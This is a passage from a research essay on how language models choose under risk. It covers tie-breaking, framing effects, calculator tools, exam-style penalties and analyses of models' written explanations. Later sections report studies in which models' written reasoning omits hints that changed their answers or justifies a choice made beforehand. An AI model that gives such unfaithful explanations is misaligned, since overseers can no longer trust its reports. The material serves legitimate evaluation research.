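| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

When the expected values were equal, these eight models gambled 10.8% to 38.1% of the time. The remaining model, GPT-4o mini, gambled in 56.6% of ties, but it also gambled 53.6% of the time when the gamble had the lower expected value, so the amounts seem to have had little effect on its choices.

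The results for ties are informative only if the model follows expected value elsewhere. The five models in the first row otherwise follow it closely, so a low rate of gambling at ties stands out. Llama 4 Maverick usually took the sure option even when the gamble was worth more, so its behaviour at ties is part of a broader reluctance to gamble. Yet it looked almost risk-neutral when Mikaelson and colleagues supplied the expected value. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the use of losses, but the contrast is another reason to test Llama with and without the expected value in the prompt.

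In a second experiment, Marks and Vollberg gave GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 similar choices, framed as stock trades. In most conditions, the models chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time and declined the gamble when the expected values were equal.

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) offered models a choice between a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, all with an expected value of 0.5. One part of the experiment presented these options to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 in mathematical notation. When the models could declare themselves indifferent, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. When they had to choose, they took the certain 0.5 points in all 399 valid answers.

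The models had evidently done the calculations, since they reported that the options were equal. In one forced choice, o3 described taking the risk-free option as "a natural tie-breaker". Payne calls the pattern an aversion to variance. However, o3 assumed in its working that value increased linearly with the payoff, which makes the chooser risk neutral by definition. Its statements of indifference were therefore correct answers to a mathematical problem, and they are weak evidence of how it would choose without that assumption.

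Position could also have influenced the forced choices, because the certain half point was always the option labelled A₁. If the models were indifferent, they might have taken the first option. Safety was o3's stated reason in that run, but to rule out a position effect for the rest, and for GPT-4o in particular, the experiment would need to put the certain option in other positions. Marks and Vollberg's result is stronger in this respect because they balanced the order.

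### Is a tie-break a preference?

Taking the sure option at a tie gives up no expected value, so it shows at most the direction of a preference, not its size. Even slight risk aversion is enough to produce this choice. A chooser with r = 0.01 is risk neutral by any practical standard, but its certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of 20 tokens is about 9.93. It would therefore always take a sure 10, but would gamble if the sure amount were 9.9.

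A model with no risk aversion could behave the same way if it chose the higher expected value and broke ties in favor of the less risky option. Unlike a risk-averse model, it would not give up any expected value for safety. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can raise the gamble's expected value slightly above the sure amount, perhaps by 0.1%, then 0.5%, then 1%. The model that prefers safety only in ties switches to the gamble at the first increase, while a risk-averse model switches only once the advantage covers its risk premium.

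Fitting a utility function can hide this distinction. Marks and Vollberg found that versions of prospect theory, which allow for curved utility, fitted best for eight of their nine models, partly, they say, because these versions captured the preference for the sure option at ties. A dataset with many ties can therefore produce curvature even if the model would never give up expected value for a sure option. Refitting the function without the ties would show whether the curvature remains.

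If a model takes the sure option at ties regardless of order and wording, it has a stable disposition to break ties that way. This disposition counts as a preference in the modest sense used for measuring risk attitudes, though a very weak one. The worded part of Payne's experiment suggests that this stability is often missing.

In that part, five models faced the same choice between 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, but within a story. One story cast the model as the coach of a team in the last two minutes of a championship game. When the score was level, the models took the certain option in 89% of answers. When the team was 15 points behind, they took the riskiest option in 86%. In a story about a change of career, they took the certain option more often when the prospects were bad (87%) than when they were good (42%). In a story about a business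 merger, no model took the riskiest option.

Calculation didn't remove these differences. Payne reports that o3 worked out the expected values correctly in about 85% of its answers to the military stories. It still took significantly more risk in two of the four stories when they described a threat instead of an opportunity. The options had equal expected values, so the framing could still determine o3's choice after a correct calculation.

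Equal expected points also don't make the options equally good in a story. To a coach, gaining 2 points rather than half a point matters only if it affects who wins. GPT-4o explained one of its risky choices by saying that a small guaranteed gain was unlikely to change the outcome. (This was poor reasoning, since 2 points would not make up a deficit of 15 either.) The model may therefore be choosing by the chance of winning rather than by expected points. Abstract tokens reduce this problem because they serve no larger purpose.

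### When the prompt states the goal

A skill test avoids these questions of purpose by telling the model what to aim for, so it measures the model's competence rather than its preferences.

The wording of the goal must make clear how the model should treat risk. In some versions of the token game, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that their goal was to maximise their tokens. This is almost clear enough, but the number of tokens from a gamble is uncertain, so "maximise" could also mean securing the best worst-case outcome. "Maximise the expected number of tokens" leaves much less room for interpretation.

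The sure amounts also determine which errors the test can detect. The gamble that pays $84 with 63% probability and $11 otherwise has an expected value of $56.99, but a chooser who forgets the second payoff values it at $52.92. If the alternative is a sure $40, this chooser still gambles and passes the test. Only a sure amount between $52.92 and $56.99 reveals the error. A skill test should therefore use the same gambles as the preference experiment, with sure amounts just above and below each expected value.

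Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models a competence test before analysing their choices in a gambling game, but the test measured consistency rather than arithmetic. A model passed if it switched consistently between the gamble and the sure amount, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did. A model that omitted the same payoff every time would also have passed. Ross, Kim and Lo did test arithmetic for another game, about dividing a sum of money, by checking that the model could work out how much each player would receive.

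The consistency test still removes models whose answers are mostly noise. Both models that passed were less risk averse about gains than people are, and treated the probabilities of gains almost exactly as stated. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities more than people do and sometimes made riskier choices than its own stated strategy implied. Ross and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, but its choices did not move substantially towards expected value. This was expected for gains, where its choices were already close to expected value.

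A preference experiment can include a few questions with right answers without mentioning a goal. When Mikaelson and colleagues pooled their results across scenarios, they excluded any set of answers in which the model took a sure amount equal to the gamble's worst payoff, or gambled when the sure amount equalled the best one. They regard such answers as failures to do the task. These questions can detect when a model has misread the options or mixed up the labels, but they require no multiplication, so they are a weak test of whether it can find an expected value.

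Passing a full skill test shows that a model can calculate when the prompt asks for the highest expected value, but it may not calculate when the prompt only asks what it prefers. Suppose a model answers 98% of skill questions correctly but chooses the option with the higher expected value in only 60% of the same questions when the prompt states no goal. Inability to calculate can explain very little of that gap. The model may prefer safer options, or it may have answered from habit without calculating.

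Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a model that can calculate may still not follow the instruction. Ross and colleagues told GPT-4 in the prompt to be more or less averse to risk or losses. Its choices about gains hardly changed, and some of its choices about losses changed in the wrong direction. A worked example of a risk-averse choice worked better than the instruction alone. Instructions may also work better when they name a procedure rather than an attitude. *Behavioral Economics of AI* compared several ways of correcting biases in language models, and an instruction to decide rationally by expected utility seemed the most effective. However, expected utility allows for risk aversion, so a model could follow that instruction and still take the 8 tokens.

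When stating a goal changes a model's choices, the original question may have left the purpose open. Mikaelson and colleagues found this in some of their realistic scenarios, where the low outcome was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. In three such scenarios, rewording the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the range of sure amounts. In some, including one about which crop to plant during a drought, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the quantity.

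In other scenarios, the low outcome had a definite stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. The models' certainty equivalents were just as far from expected value at first, but the same kinds of rewording moved them by only 1% to 6%. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated consequence gives the model a single rule to follow, which is to avoid crossing the threshold. A model that keeps to such a rule when told to maximise a quantity will fail a skill test based on that scenario, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

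## What would a calculator or code tool add?

A model given a calculator or code tool still has to decide what to calculate, but software does the arithmetic. Stating the expected value in the prompt removes both steps. No experiment published by October 2026 appears to have given a language model such a tool while measuring its risk attitude. We can still infer much of what a tool would add from how tool calls work, and an experiment with exam questions provides some related evidence.

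### What happens in a tool call

A model might have to choose between a sure $35 and a gamble that pays $84 with 37% probability and $11 otherwise. The prompt describes the tool and the format for using it. The model writes a request in that format, such as 0.37 × 84 + 0.63 × 11. The program running the model detects the request, pauses the model's output and passes the expression to ordinary software, which returns 38.01. The program adds this result to the conversation, and the model continues its response and chooses.

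The software won't get a product or a sum wrong, so the tool removes that kind of error. But it evaluates whatever the model wrote, even if the expression is wrong:

| What the model does | Expression | Result | Option with the higher value by that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the expected value | 0.37 × 84 + 0.63 × 11 | 38.01 | gamble |
| Forgets the $11 payoff | 0.37 × 84 | 31.08 | $35 |
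| Misreads 37% as 27% | 0.27 × 84 + 0.73 × 11 | 30.71 | $35 |
| Ignores the probabilities | (84 + 11) / 2 | 47.50 | gamble |

A model that ignores the probabilities can make the same choice as one that calculates correctly. The experimenter can't detect this mistake from the choice alone, but can find it by reading the expression in the log of calculator calls. This is an advantage over built-in reasoning, which some providers return only as a summary.

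A model may also obtain 38.01 and still take the $35, either because it dislikes risk or because it ignored the result. Having the tool return a false result can help tell these two reasons apart, just as putting a false expected value in the prompt can. If the tool returned 68.01, a moderately risk-averse model that relied on the result should gamble.

### What the expression reveals

A model that asks for an expected value has already picked a standard for comparing the options. It could have picked another. With logarithmic utility (the r = 1 case of the power function), the gamble's certainty equivalent is:

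e^(0.37 × ln 84 + 0.63 × ln 11) ≈ $23.34

By this standard the model should take the $35. Or suppose the prompt mentions a $30 bill that the chooser has to pay from the proceeds. The model might then calculate the chance of being unable to pay it, which is 63% with the gamble and zero with the $35, so this also favours the $35. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher who saw only the choice and blamed miscalculation would be wrong.

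A tool call is less informative when the model uses it to compute the expected value, because the model may then weigh that figure against the risk. The tool can also influence what the model calculates. A basic calculator may not have logarithms, and a description such as "useful for computing expected values" suggests which standard to use. A code tool with a neutral description gives the model more choice about what to calculate.

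Code can introduce its own error if the model simulates the gamble instead of calculating its expected value exactly. The standard deviation of this gamble's payoff is about $35, so the average of 1,000 simulated plays will typically miss the true $38.01 by about a dollar. An error of that size hardly matters when the alternative is a sure $35, but it could easily reverse the comparison with a sure $37.50.

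### Optional and compulsory tools

If the tool is optional, the model's use of it shows whether it treats calculation as relevant, but it may call the tool mainly for certain kinds of gamble. Requiring a call before every choice avoids this selective use. However, the model can comply with a useless call such as 1 + 1, and the requirement is itself a strong hint that the result should determine the choice.

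The experimenter can also build a tool that takes each payoff and its probability and returns the expected value. If the tool rejected probabilities that don't add up to 100%, it would catch the forgotten $11 payoff but not the misread probability, because 27% and 73% still add up to 100%. Giving the model this tool is close to printing the expected value in the prompt, except that the model has to copy the numbers correctly.

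A tool that returns several statistics puts less emphasis on any one of them. For the same gamble, it might report an expected value of $38.01, a median of $11, a standard deviation of $35.24 and a 37% chance of beating the sure $35. The expected value is a reason to take the gamble, but the median and the chance of beating $35 are reasons to take the sure sum. A model that still takes the $35 has seen the correct expected value along with other reasons to choose either way. The order of the statistics could affect the choice, so the experimenter should vary it.

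Any of these tools also gives the model a chance to reason, since it has to write an expression before it chooses. Comparing tool access with a direct answer therefore mixes the effect of correct arithmetic with the effect of setting out the problem. A better baseline would have the model write the expression and evaluate it without a tool.

### How much does a call change the choice?

Suppose a model chooses the option with the higher expected value in 50% of trials without a tool, and in 62% when the prompt offers an optional calculator. It calls the calculator in 60% of those trials. (These numbers are invented.) It is tempting to compare the trials with and without a call:

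| | Would call the tool (60% of trials) | Would not call it (40%) | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool on offer | 55% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Tool on offer | 75% | 42.5% | 62% |

Within the tool condition, the model chooses the option with the higher expected value 32.5 percentage points more often when it calls the tool than when it doesn't. But it would have done 12.5 points better on those gambles even without the tool, so the calls themselves add only 20 points. In a real experiment, the researcher could not fill in the first two cells of the top row, because they could not observe which gambles would have led to a call if the tool had been available.

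The overall figures still provide an estimate if the researcher assigned the offer at random. The offer raised the share of higher-value choices by 12 points, and the model made a call in 60% of trials, so the average effect per call is:

(62 − 50) / 0.6 = 20 points

This division assumes that the offer changes nothing unless the model makes a call. That is doubtful here, because offering a calculator suggests that the question calls for computing. The model might do the sum in its head, so to speak, or lean towards the higher average without touching the tool. If the offer alone adds d points on average across all trials, the effect per call is (12 − d) / 0.6:

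| Effect of the offer alone | Estimated effect per call |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points |
| 3 points | 15 points |
| 6 points | 10 points |
| 12 points | 0 points |

To estimate d, the experimenter needs a control that resembles the offer. A tool that returns today's date would show whether a tool description affects the choice at all, but it doesn't suggest computing. A calculator that accepts an expression and then returns an error message is a closer match. If the model chooses the higher expected value just as often after an error as after a result, it didn't need the result. (It should have to choose immediately after the error, or it may do the sum in writing.)

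Comparing two prompts can mislead if one contains more text than the other. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes a game in which a bet wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, for an average loss of 10 cents per dollar. In one arm of the experiment, four models went bankrupt at least as often when the prompt stated both the payout and the win rate as when it didn't. However, prompts with both facts also tended to contain more of the other optional passages, and the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with no optional passages to 59.0% with all five. Among prompts with the same number of passages, those that stated both facts had lower bankruptcy rates. A researcher who adds a tool description to a prompt should likewise compare the result with that of a prompt of similar length and content.

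### Exam questions with a penalty for wrong answers

The closest evidence comes from a task in which the model has to work out the odds itself. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions and let them decline to answer. In the harshest of the four main scoring schemes, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 8 and declining scored 0. The researchers told the model in the prompt to score as high as possible.

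Answering is therefore a gamble, while declining always scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected value of answering is p − 8(1 − p) = 9p − 8, which is positive only when p is above 8/9, or about 89%. Because the prompt sets a goal, the experiment measures the model's skill rather than its risk preference.

Wu and colleagues split the task into answering the question, estimating confidence in the answer, and using expected values to decide whether to submit it. They tried putting all three steps in one prompt and giving each step its own prompt. When the steps were separate, the last prompt contained the model's earlier answer, its stated confidence, and the scoring rules.

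They tested six OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from 2024 on a general test (MMLU), medical licensing questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table gives the average score per question under the 8-point penalty. A perfect score is 1, and a model that declined every question would score 0.

| Questions | No scoring rules or option to decline | Rules and option stated | Three steps in one prompt | Three separate prompts |
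|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |

Putting the steps in separate prompts helped a great deal, but listing them in one prompt hardly helped. Even with separate prompts, the models would on average have done better on MedQA and GPQA by declining every question. Two models with built-in reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved on GPQA with separate prompts, but their scores too stayed below zero.

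The revised version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* examines 100 of the models' explanations to find out why they did badly on the unsplit task. Four calculated an expected value, all correctly, and the other 96 relied on a general impression. One model was 95% confident but declined to answer because "the potential loss outweighs the potential gain". At that confidence, answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points. In an experiment that set no goal, this refusal would look like risk aversion.

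Those four calculations contained no errors for a calculator to correct. A calculator could have helped with the other 96 answers only by getting the model to calculate, and a request to do so might have worked just as well.

The models behaved differently in a test without questions, where they could open one of four boxes, one of which held a prize, or open none. The scoring schemes were the same, and the printed prompt asked only for a letter. This time 95 of 100 sampled outputs used expected values, and the models declined almost every gamble with a negative expected value. A price list is more like the boxes than an exam, so a calculator might add little there when the prompt tells the model to maximise its score. Without that goal, the models may calculate less readily.

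### Why splitting the task is not the same as adding a tool

In the split task, the model still does its own arithmetic. The separate prompts change what it has to attend to, and the last one presents the exam question as something like a simple gamble with a stated probability. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* suggests that a model could use a calculator in this last step but does not test this.

The results for individual models also show that higher scores need not come from more calculation. On GPQA with the 8-point penalty, separate prompts raised GPT-4o's score from −3.21 to −0.05, and 98% of its outputs contained an expected-value calculation. GPT-4o mini improved slightly more, from −4.27 to −0.97, but only 10% of its outputs contained one. (GPT-4o mini also did the classifying, from six examples, so these shares are approximate.)

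GPT-4o mini seems to have become more willing to decline questions whatever the stakes. When a correct answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost only 1, a random guess earned 1.25 points on average, so the model should have answered every question. Instead, separate prompts reduced its GPQA score from 0.32 to 0.14 (out of 1), and Wu and colleagues found that larger drops like this went with more refusals. GPT-4o's score rose slightly. An experiment with a tool should therefore include gambles where caution lowers the expected payoff as well as gambles where it raises it, so that a general shift towards caution isn't mistaken for better calculation.

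On the exam task, a calculator also can't correct a model's misjudgment of its own accuracy. The six models answered slightly less than half of the GPQA questions correctly. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right half the time, the calculator will return an expected value of 0.55 points when the true figure is 0.5 − 4 = −3.5. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary risk questions, which state the probabilities.

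Researchers can also take a model's own confidence as given. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this when it estimated each model's utility function from its decisions and its stated chances of success. Given those stated chances, the decisions were approximately rational, and every model was risk averse. The estimates assume that the models combined the chances with the payoffs correctly. A compulsory calculator would help test that assumption, because its log would show which probabilities each model used and what calculations it did with them.

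## When a model turns down the higher expected value, has it miscalculated?

A certainty equivalent summarises hundreds of answers, so it can't show why a model gave any one of them. If the model wrote out its reasoning, then each time it turned down the higher expected value, we can check whether it worked out the gamble's expected value, whether it got that value right, and whether its choice followed from what it had written.

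The earlier choice was between a sure $35 and a gamble that pays $84 with 37% probability and $11 otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of $38.01. In each of these invented replies, the model takes the $35.

| Type of deviation | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Not computed | "A 37% chance is too low to rely on. I'll take the $35." |
| Computed wrongly | "The gamble is worth 0.37 × 84 = $31.08, so the $35 is better." |
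| Computed rightly and overridden | "The gamble averages $38.01, but it usually pays only $11. I'll take the $35." |
| Computed rightly and contradicted by a slip | "The gamble averages $38.01, and I want the higher average. My choice is the $35." |

Failing to calculate the expected value counts as a miscalculation, as before, although a model that skipped this step might have taken the $35 anyway. A model that calculates correctly and still takes the $35 gives up $3.01 on average, despite having worked out that the gamble is worth more. If a model instead makes an arithmetic error, a correct calculation would have led it to choose the gamble. This scheme doesn't cover ties, such as o3's choice of the certain half point in Payne's experiment.

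Researchers have found slips in other tasks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models had to calculate a score for each option and choose the highest. One model's working was correct in 89% of its explanations, but the paper describes a "knowing-doing gap" between the working and the actions. In a similar test in *PaperGuide* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5 7B identified the best option in only 13.7% of steps, and it then chose that option 41.6% of the time.

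One way to tell a slip from an override is to keep the written reasoning fixed and have the model produce the final answer again, perhaps 20 times. A random slip should rarely recur. This test won't catch a model that has confused the option labels, because it will probably repeat the mistake.

### What 13,538 deviations contained

Mikaelson and colleagues classified deviations from expected value in an older and a newer model from each of seven families, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.6. They collected all 13,538 replies in which a model chose the lower expected value and added a sample of replies in which it chose the higher one. The questions came from realistic scenarios and from a version of the token game in which the tokens earned money for a person.

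Two judge models, Qwen3.7-Max and Inkling, coded each reply. Both came from developers outside the seven families. They were given the correct expected value but were not told which model had written the reply. They attributed each deviation to a miscalculation, the scenario, a risk preference the replying model assumed, another reason, or no reason. There was no separate category for slips.

The researchers used a code only if the judges' agreement on it reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.61. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If two judges each label 10% of replies as miscalculations at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of replies, so agreement of 94% would give a kappa of (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67. The codes the researchers used had kappas of 0.66 to 0.95. A third model reviewed the disagreements, and 96 replies still had at least one unsettled code, which the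 researchers left out.

Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of their deviations, and the value was rarely wrong. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's deviations, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%.

The other three models stated an expected value less often: GPT-5.6 in 62% of its deviations, GPT-4o in 52% and Llama 3.3 in 31%. Llama 3.3 gave no figure in 69% of its deviations and still stayed within the 5% limit, so "miscalculation" in this analysis must mean a wrong figure rather than a missing one. We can't tell how many deviations a calculation would have prevented, particularly for Llama 3.3.

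For GPT-4o there is a further clue. It stated an expected value in 54% of all its replies, almost the same share as in its deviations. If skipping the calculation had caused many of the deviations, the figure should have been missing from them more often than from the rest. (The comparison is rough, because the overall share is an average that gives equal weight to each combination of scenario and sure amount.)

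GPT-5.6 stated the figure in 94% of its replies overall, but less often when it deviated. A missing figure doesn't always mean the model was wrong about which option was worth more. In one deviation, GPT-5.6 Sol gave no number but wrote that the riskier option had "higher expected returns."

When the older models turned down the higher expected value, the scenario was usually the reason. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 gave it more weight than the expected values in a larger share of replies than their successors did. The newer models were also more likely to ignore the scenario when they chose the higher expected value. GPT-4o ignored it in 35% of those replies, and GPT-5.6 in 93%. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are more consistent because they act on the expected value, which older models could already compute.

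This is good evidence about models that explain their answers, but we can infer little from it about models that answer directly. The arithmetic was also easy, because every gamble had even odds.

### The pension fund

In the teachers' pension scenario, one fund offers a known annual return over the next decade, and that return varies from question to question. The other fund has equal chances of returning 12% or 2% a year, for an average of 7%.

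Even the right calculation is debatable here. GPT-5.6 sometimes worked out the expected wealth after ten years from each dollar invested:

0.5 × 1.12^10 + 0.5 × 1.02^10 ≈ 2.16

A sure fund would have to return 8.0% a year to match the riskier fund's expected final wealth. With logarithmic utility of final wealth, the riskier fund is worth as much as a sure fund returning 6.9% a year. So if the sure fund returns 7.5%, a model that maximises expected wealth should choose the riskier fund, but an analyst who compares average annual returns will count that choice as a deviation.

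An initial screening treated formulas specific to a scenario's subject as errors, but Mikaelson and colleagues then counted them separately. They found 82 replies that used such a formula, 74 of them in the pension scenario. Newer models wrote 73 of the 82. In 53 replies, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value.

The transcript analysis included Anthropic's Sonnet models but not Claude Opus 5. Several of Opus 5's pension replies are published, however, including the one described earlier, in which it chose the safer fund despite the lower expected return. The safer fund had a sure return of 6%, and Opus 5 also calculated that the riskier fund had the higher expected wealth after ten years (2.16 times the starting amount, against 1.79). It argued that, because pensions were fixed, a decade at 2% could mean benefit cuts or higher contributions, while much of any surplus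 would bring members little benefit. It also appealed to fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to manage the money prudently for its owners, who had not consented to the risk.

Opus 5 did the arithmetic correctly, so a miscalculation doesn't explain why it turned down the higher expected value. It could have been risk averse, valued the payoffs differently, or followed a rule about what a fund manager is allowed to do.

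If it is risk aversion, the choice implies a minimum value of r. Applying the power utility function to wealth after ten years gives these thresholds for the published replies:

| Sure return | Opus 5's choice | r needed to prefer the sure fund |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | sure fund | above 1.3 |
| 6% | sure fund | above 1.8 |
| 5% | sure fund in one reply, riskier fund in another | above 2.8 |

These values are high for this model, whose premium at $10 million in the stakes experiment corresponded to an r of only about 1.1. Its caution grew with the stakes, and a pension fund can hold far more than $10 million, so we can't rule out risk aversion. But a fixed r would produce both answers at 5% only through choice noise.

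On the second interpretation, the real payoff is meeting the obligations, not earning the percentages in the prompt. Opus 5 wrote that the goal was "maximizing the probability of meeting those obligations". The best choice then depends on the return needed to meet them, which the prompt doesn't give. If the required return is 5%, a sure 6% is better because it always meets the obligations, while the riskier fund meets them half the time. If it is 7%, the riskier fund is better because it still meets them half the time and a sure 6% never does.

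The published replies include an example of this. When the sure return was 5%, Opus 5 wrote in both replies that this would fall short of the roughly 7% that pension funds typically assume. It took the sure fund anyway in one reply, on the grounds that a predictable shortfall is manageable, and the riskier fund in the other, on the grounds that the sure one "locks in a shortfall". Since the two choices were opposite, the shortfall alone can't explain them.

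If Opus 5 had followed a strict rule against staking retirement savings on one coin flip, it would have chosen the sure fund both times. It may instead have weighed prudence against the return, and done so differently in each reply. Its choices in the token game also seem to depend on whom the decision is for, since its certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a person. The lower figure for a person could reflect a duty of care towards people, or just a belief that people dislike risk, because the task was to estimate what the person would prefer.

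In the reply that chose the riskier fund, Opus 5 wrongly claimed that even with an r of 10, the fund was worth a sure return of about 5.9%, more than the 5% on offer. That figure is right for one year's growth, but a single draw sets the return for the whole decade, and the equivalent sure return is about 2.8% when utility depends on final wealth. In the reply that chose the sure fund, Opus 5 correctly said that an r of about 5 would justify its choice. An analyst who checks for errors only in replies that turn down the higher expected value would miss the 5.9% mistake, because it supported the option with the higher expected value.

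In another scenario, Opus 5 could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It calculated the gamble's average of 45 but chose the 14, explaining that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Fitting this choice with a utility function that rises with the number of independent decisions requires an r of about 3. But if the model prefers more human oversight, the sure option is also better on average, and we can't infer the model's attitude to risk from the choice.

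### Does the written reason explain the choice?

All of this assumes that the explanations describe how the models chose. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. Individual models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The lowest rate for any type of hint was 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency.

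A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' built-in reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers may also leave it out because they are shorter. The pension replies come from the models' visible output, not their built-in reasoning, so they may also leave out things the built-in reasoning would show. The percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

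A pension decision has no planted hint and no answer key. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) studies decisions closer to this one, about hiring, loans and university admissions. It tests for features of an application that significantly change the model's decision but that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning, and it found such features in the hiring task. In the pension scenario, an unmentioned influence could be as simple as the word "teachers" or the order of the funds.

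The ease of the arithmetic makes the problem worse. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to read two large models' final answers from their internal activity. On easy questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before it appeared in the written reasoning. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found that when using a hint took substantial computation, most of eleven models rarely followed it without mentioning it. Averaging 12 and 2 takes almost no computation, so a model could choose a fund before it starts writing and then write a justification.

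Other evidence, however, suggests that a model's reports about its own choices can be partly accurate. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had GPT-4o make everyday choices on behalf of various characters and then report how much weight it had given to each attribute of the options. The reported weights correlated at 0.46 with the weights inferred from its choices, and at 0.71 after training in this kind of reporting. At 0.46, the reports accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the inferred weights, which is not enough to establish why the model made one particular choice.

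*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how far a model's answer depended on something other than the reasoning steps that should support it. Less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. If this also holds for gambles, explanations will be least reliable near the certainty equivalent, where they matter most for interpreting a price list. The study found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, so correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the rest of the explanation is faithful.

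### What a correct sum establishes

If a correct expected value appears before the choice, the model could produce the number and had it available when it chose. This is true of most deviations by eleven of the fourteen models in the transcript analysis, so an inability to do the sum doesn't explain those deviations. The model may still not have used the number, and the reason it gave may not have been the real one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the same distinction between reasoning that contains enough information for the answer and reasoning that the model relied on.

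A correct expected-value calculation doesn't completely rule out an earlier error. A model could underestimate the gamble, settle on the sure amount, and then calculate correctly but find reasons to keep its choice. A wrong calculation also may not have caused the choice that follows it, because a model that had already settled on the sure amount could have produced a low figure for the gamble to match.

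Experimenters can test these possibilities by changing the model's reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes one standard method, which is to insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. For a gamble, experimenters could also replace a wrong expected value with the right one before the model continues. If the model still takes the sure amount, the wrong figure probably wasn't why it turned down the gamble.

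An experimenter can test a model's stated reason by changing the prompt. *Position* (2026) describes a test that alters the factors the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to investigate why Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" left the arithmetic unchanged, but the mistake then appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the names had misled the model.

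In the pension scenario, the experimenter could add that the fund has no fixed obligations and that its members have agreed to the risk. If Opus 5 still took the sure 6% as often as before, the obligations and the lack of consent would be poor explanations for its choice, however prominently it cited them. If it switched to the riskier fund, at least one of the two probably mattered, and changing them one at a time would show which.

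## What can be inferred from choices that hold and choices that shift?

A preference about risk, as defined so far, must persist when the model values the options correctly. But habits and misunderstandings can persist too, so a choice that stays the same when the calculation becomes easier may not reflect a preference. If the choice changes, the original may not have been an error, because most ways of making a calculation easier also change something else.

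### When a choice holds

Suppose a model chooses a guaranteed 8 tokens, listed first, over an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. It makes the same choice whether it answers directly, reasons first, is given the expected value or has a calculator. A moderate dislike of risk would explain this, but so would a fixed rule, such as always taking the option with the larger guaranteed payoff. The model may also have learned the answer to this particular question in training, or it may favour whichever option comes first.

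The model may also misinterpret the question in a way that a correct expected value doesn't fix. For example, it might treat the gamble as costing 8 tokens to play. It would then correctly value the gamble at 10, subtract 8, and choose the sure amount over the remaining 2.

Small changes to the question can separate these explanations. The table shows which option the model should choose after each change.

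| Explanation | Gamble listed first | Sure amount cut to 1 | Gamble pays 20 or 9 | 10.96 for certain or an even chance of 27.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate dislike of risk | sure | gamble | gamble | sure |
| Takes the larger guaranteed payoff | sure | sure | gamble | sure |
| Learned this answer in training | sure | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |
| Takes the first option | gamble | sure | sure | sure |
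| Thinks the gamble costs the sure amount | sure | gamble | sure | sure |

When the gamble pays 20 or 9, even its worse outcome is better than the sure 8, so a model that takes the 8 has made an error whatever its attitude to risk. The last column keeps the original proportions but uses less familiar numbers. An experimenter should try many such versions, because a model that had only learned the original answer could choose the sure amount in one of them by chance.

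Stable risk neutrality also needs checking, because a model may calculate expected values and pick the larger one whatever the payoffs are for. To test this, the experimenter could say that the player needs at least 5 tokens to stay in the game. The sure 8 tokens always meet that need and the gamble fails to meet it half the time, so a model that still gambles is probably applying a routine without considering what the tokens are for.

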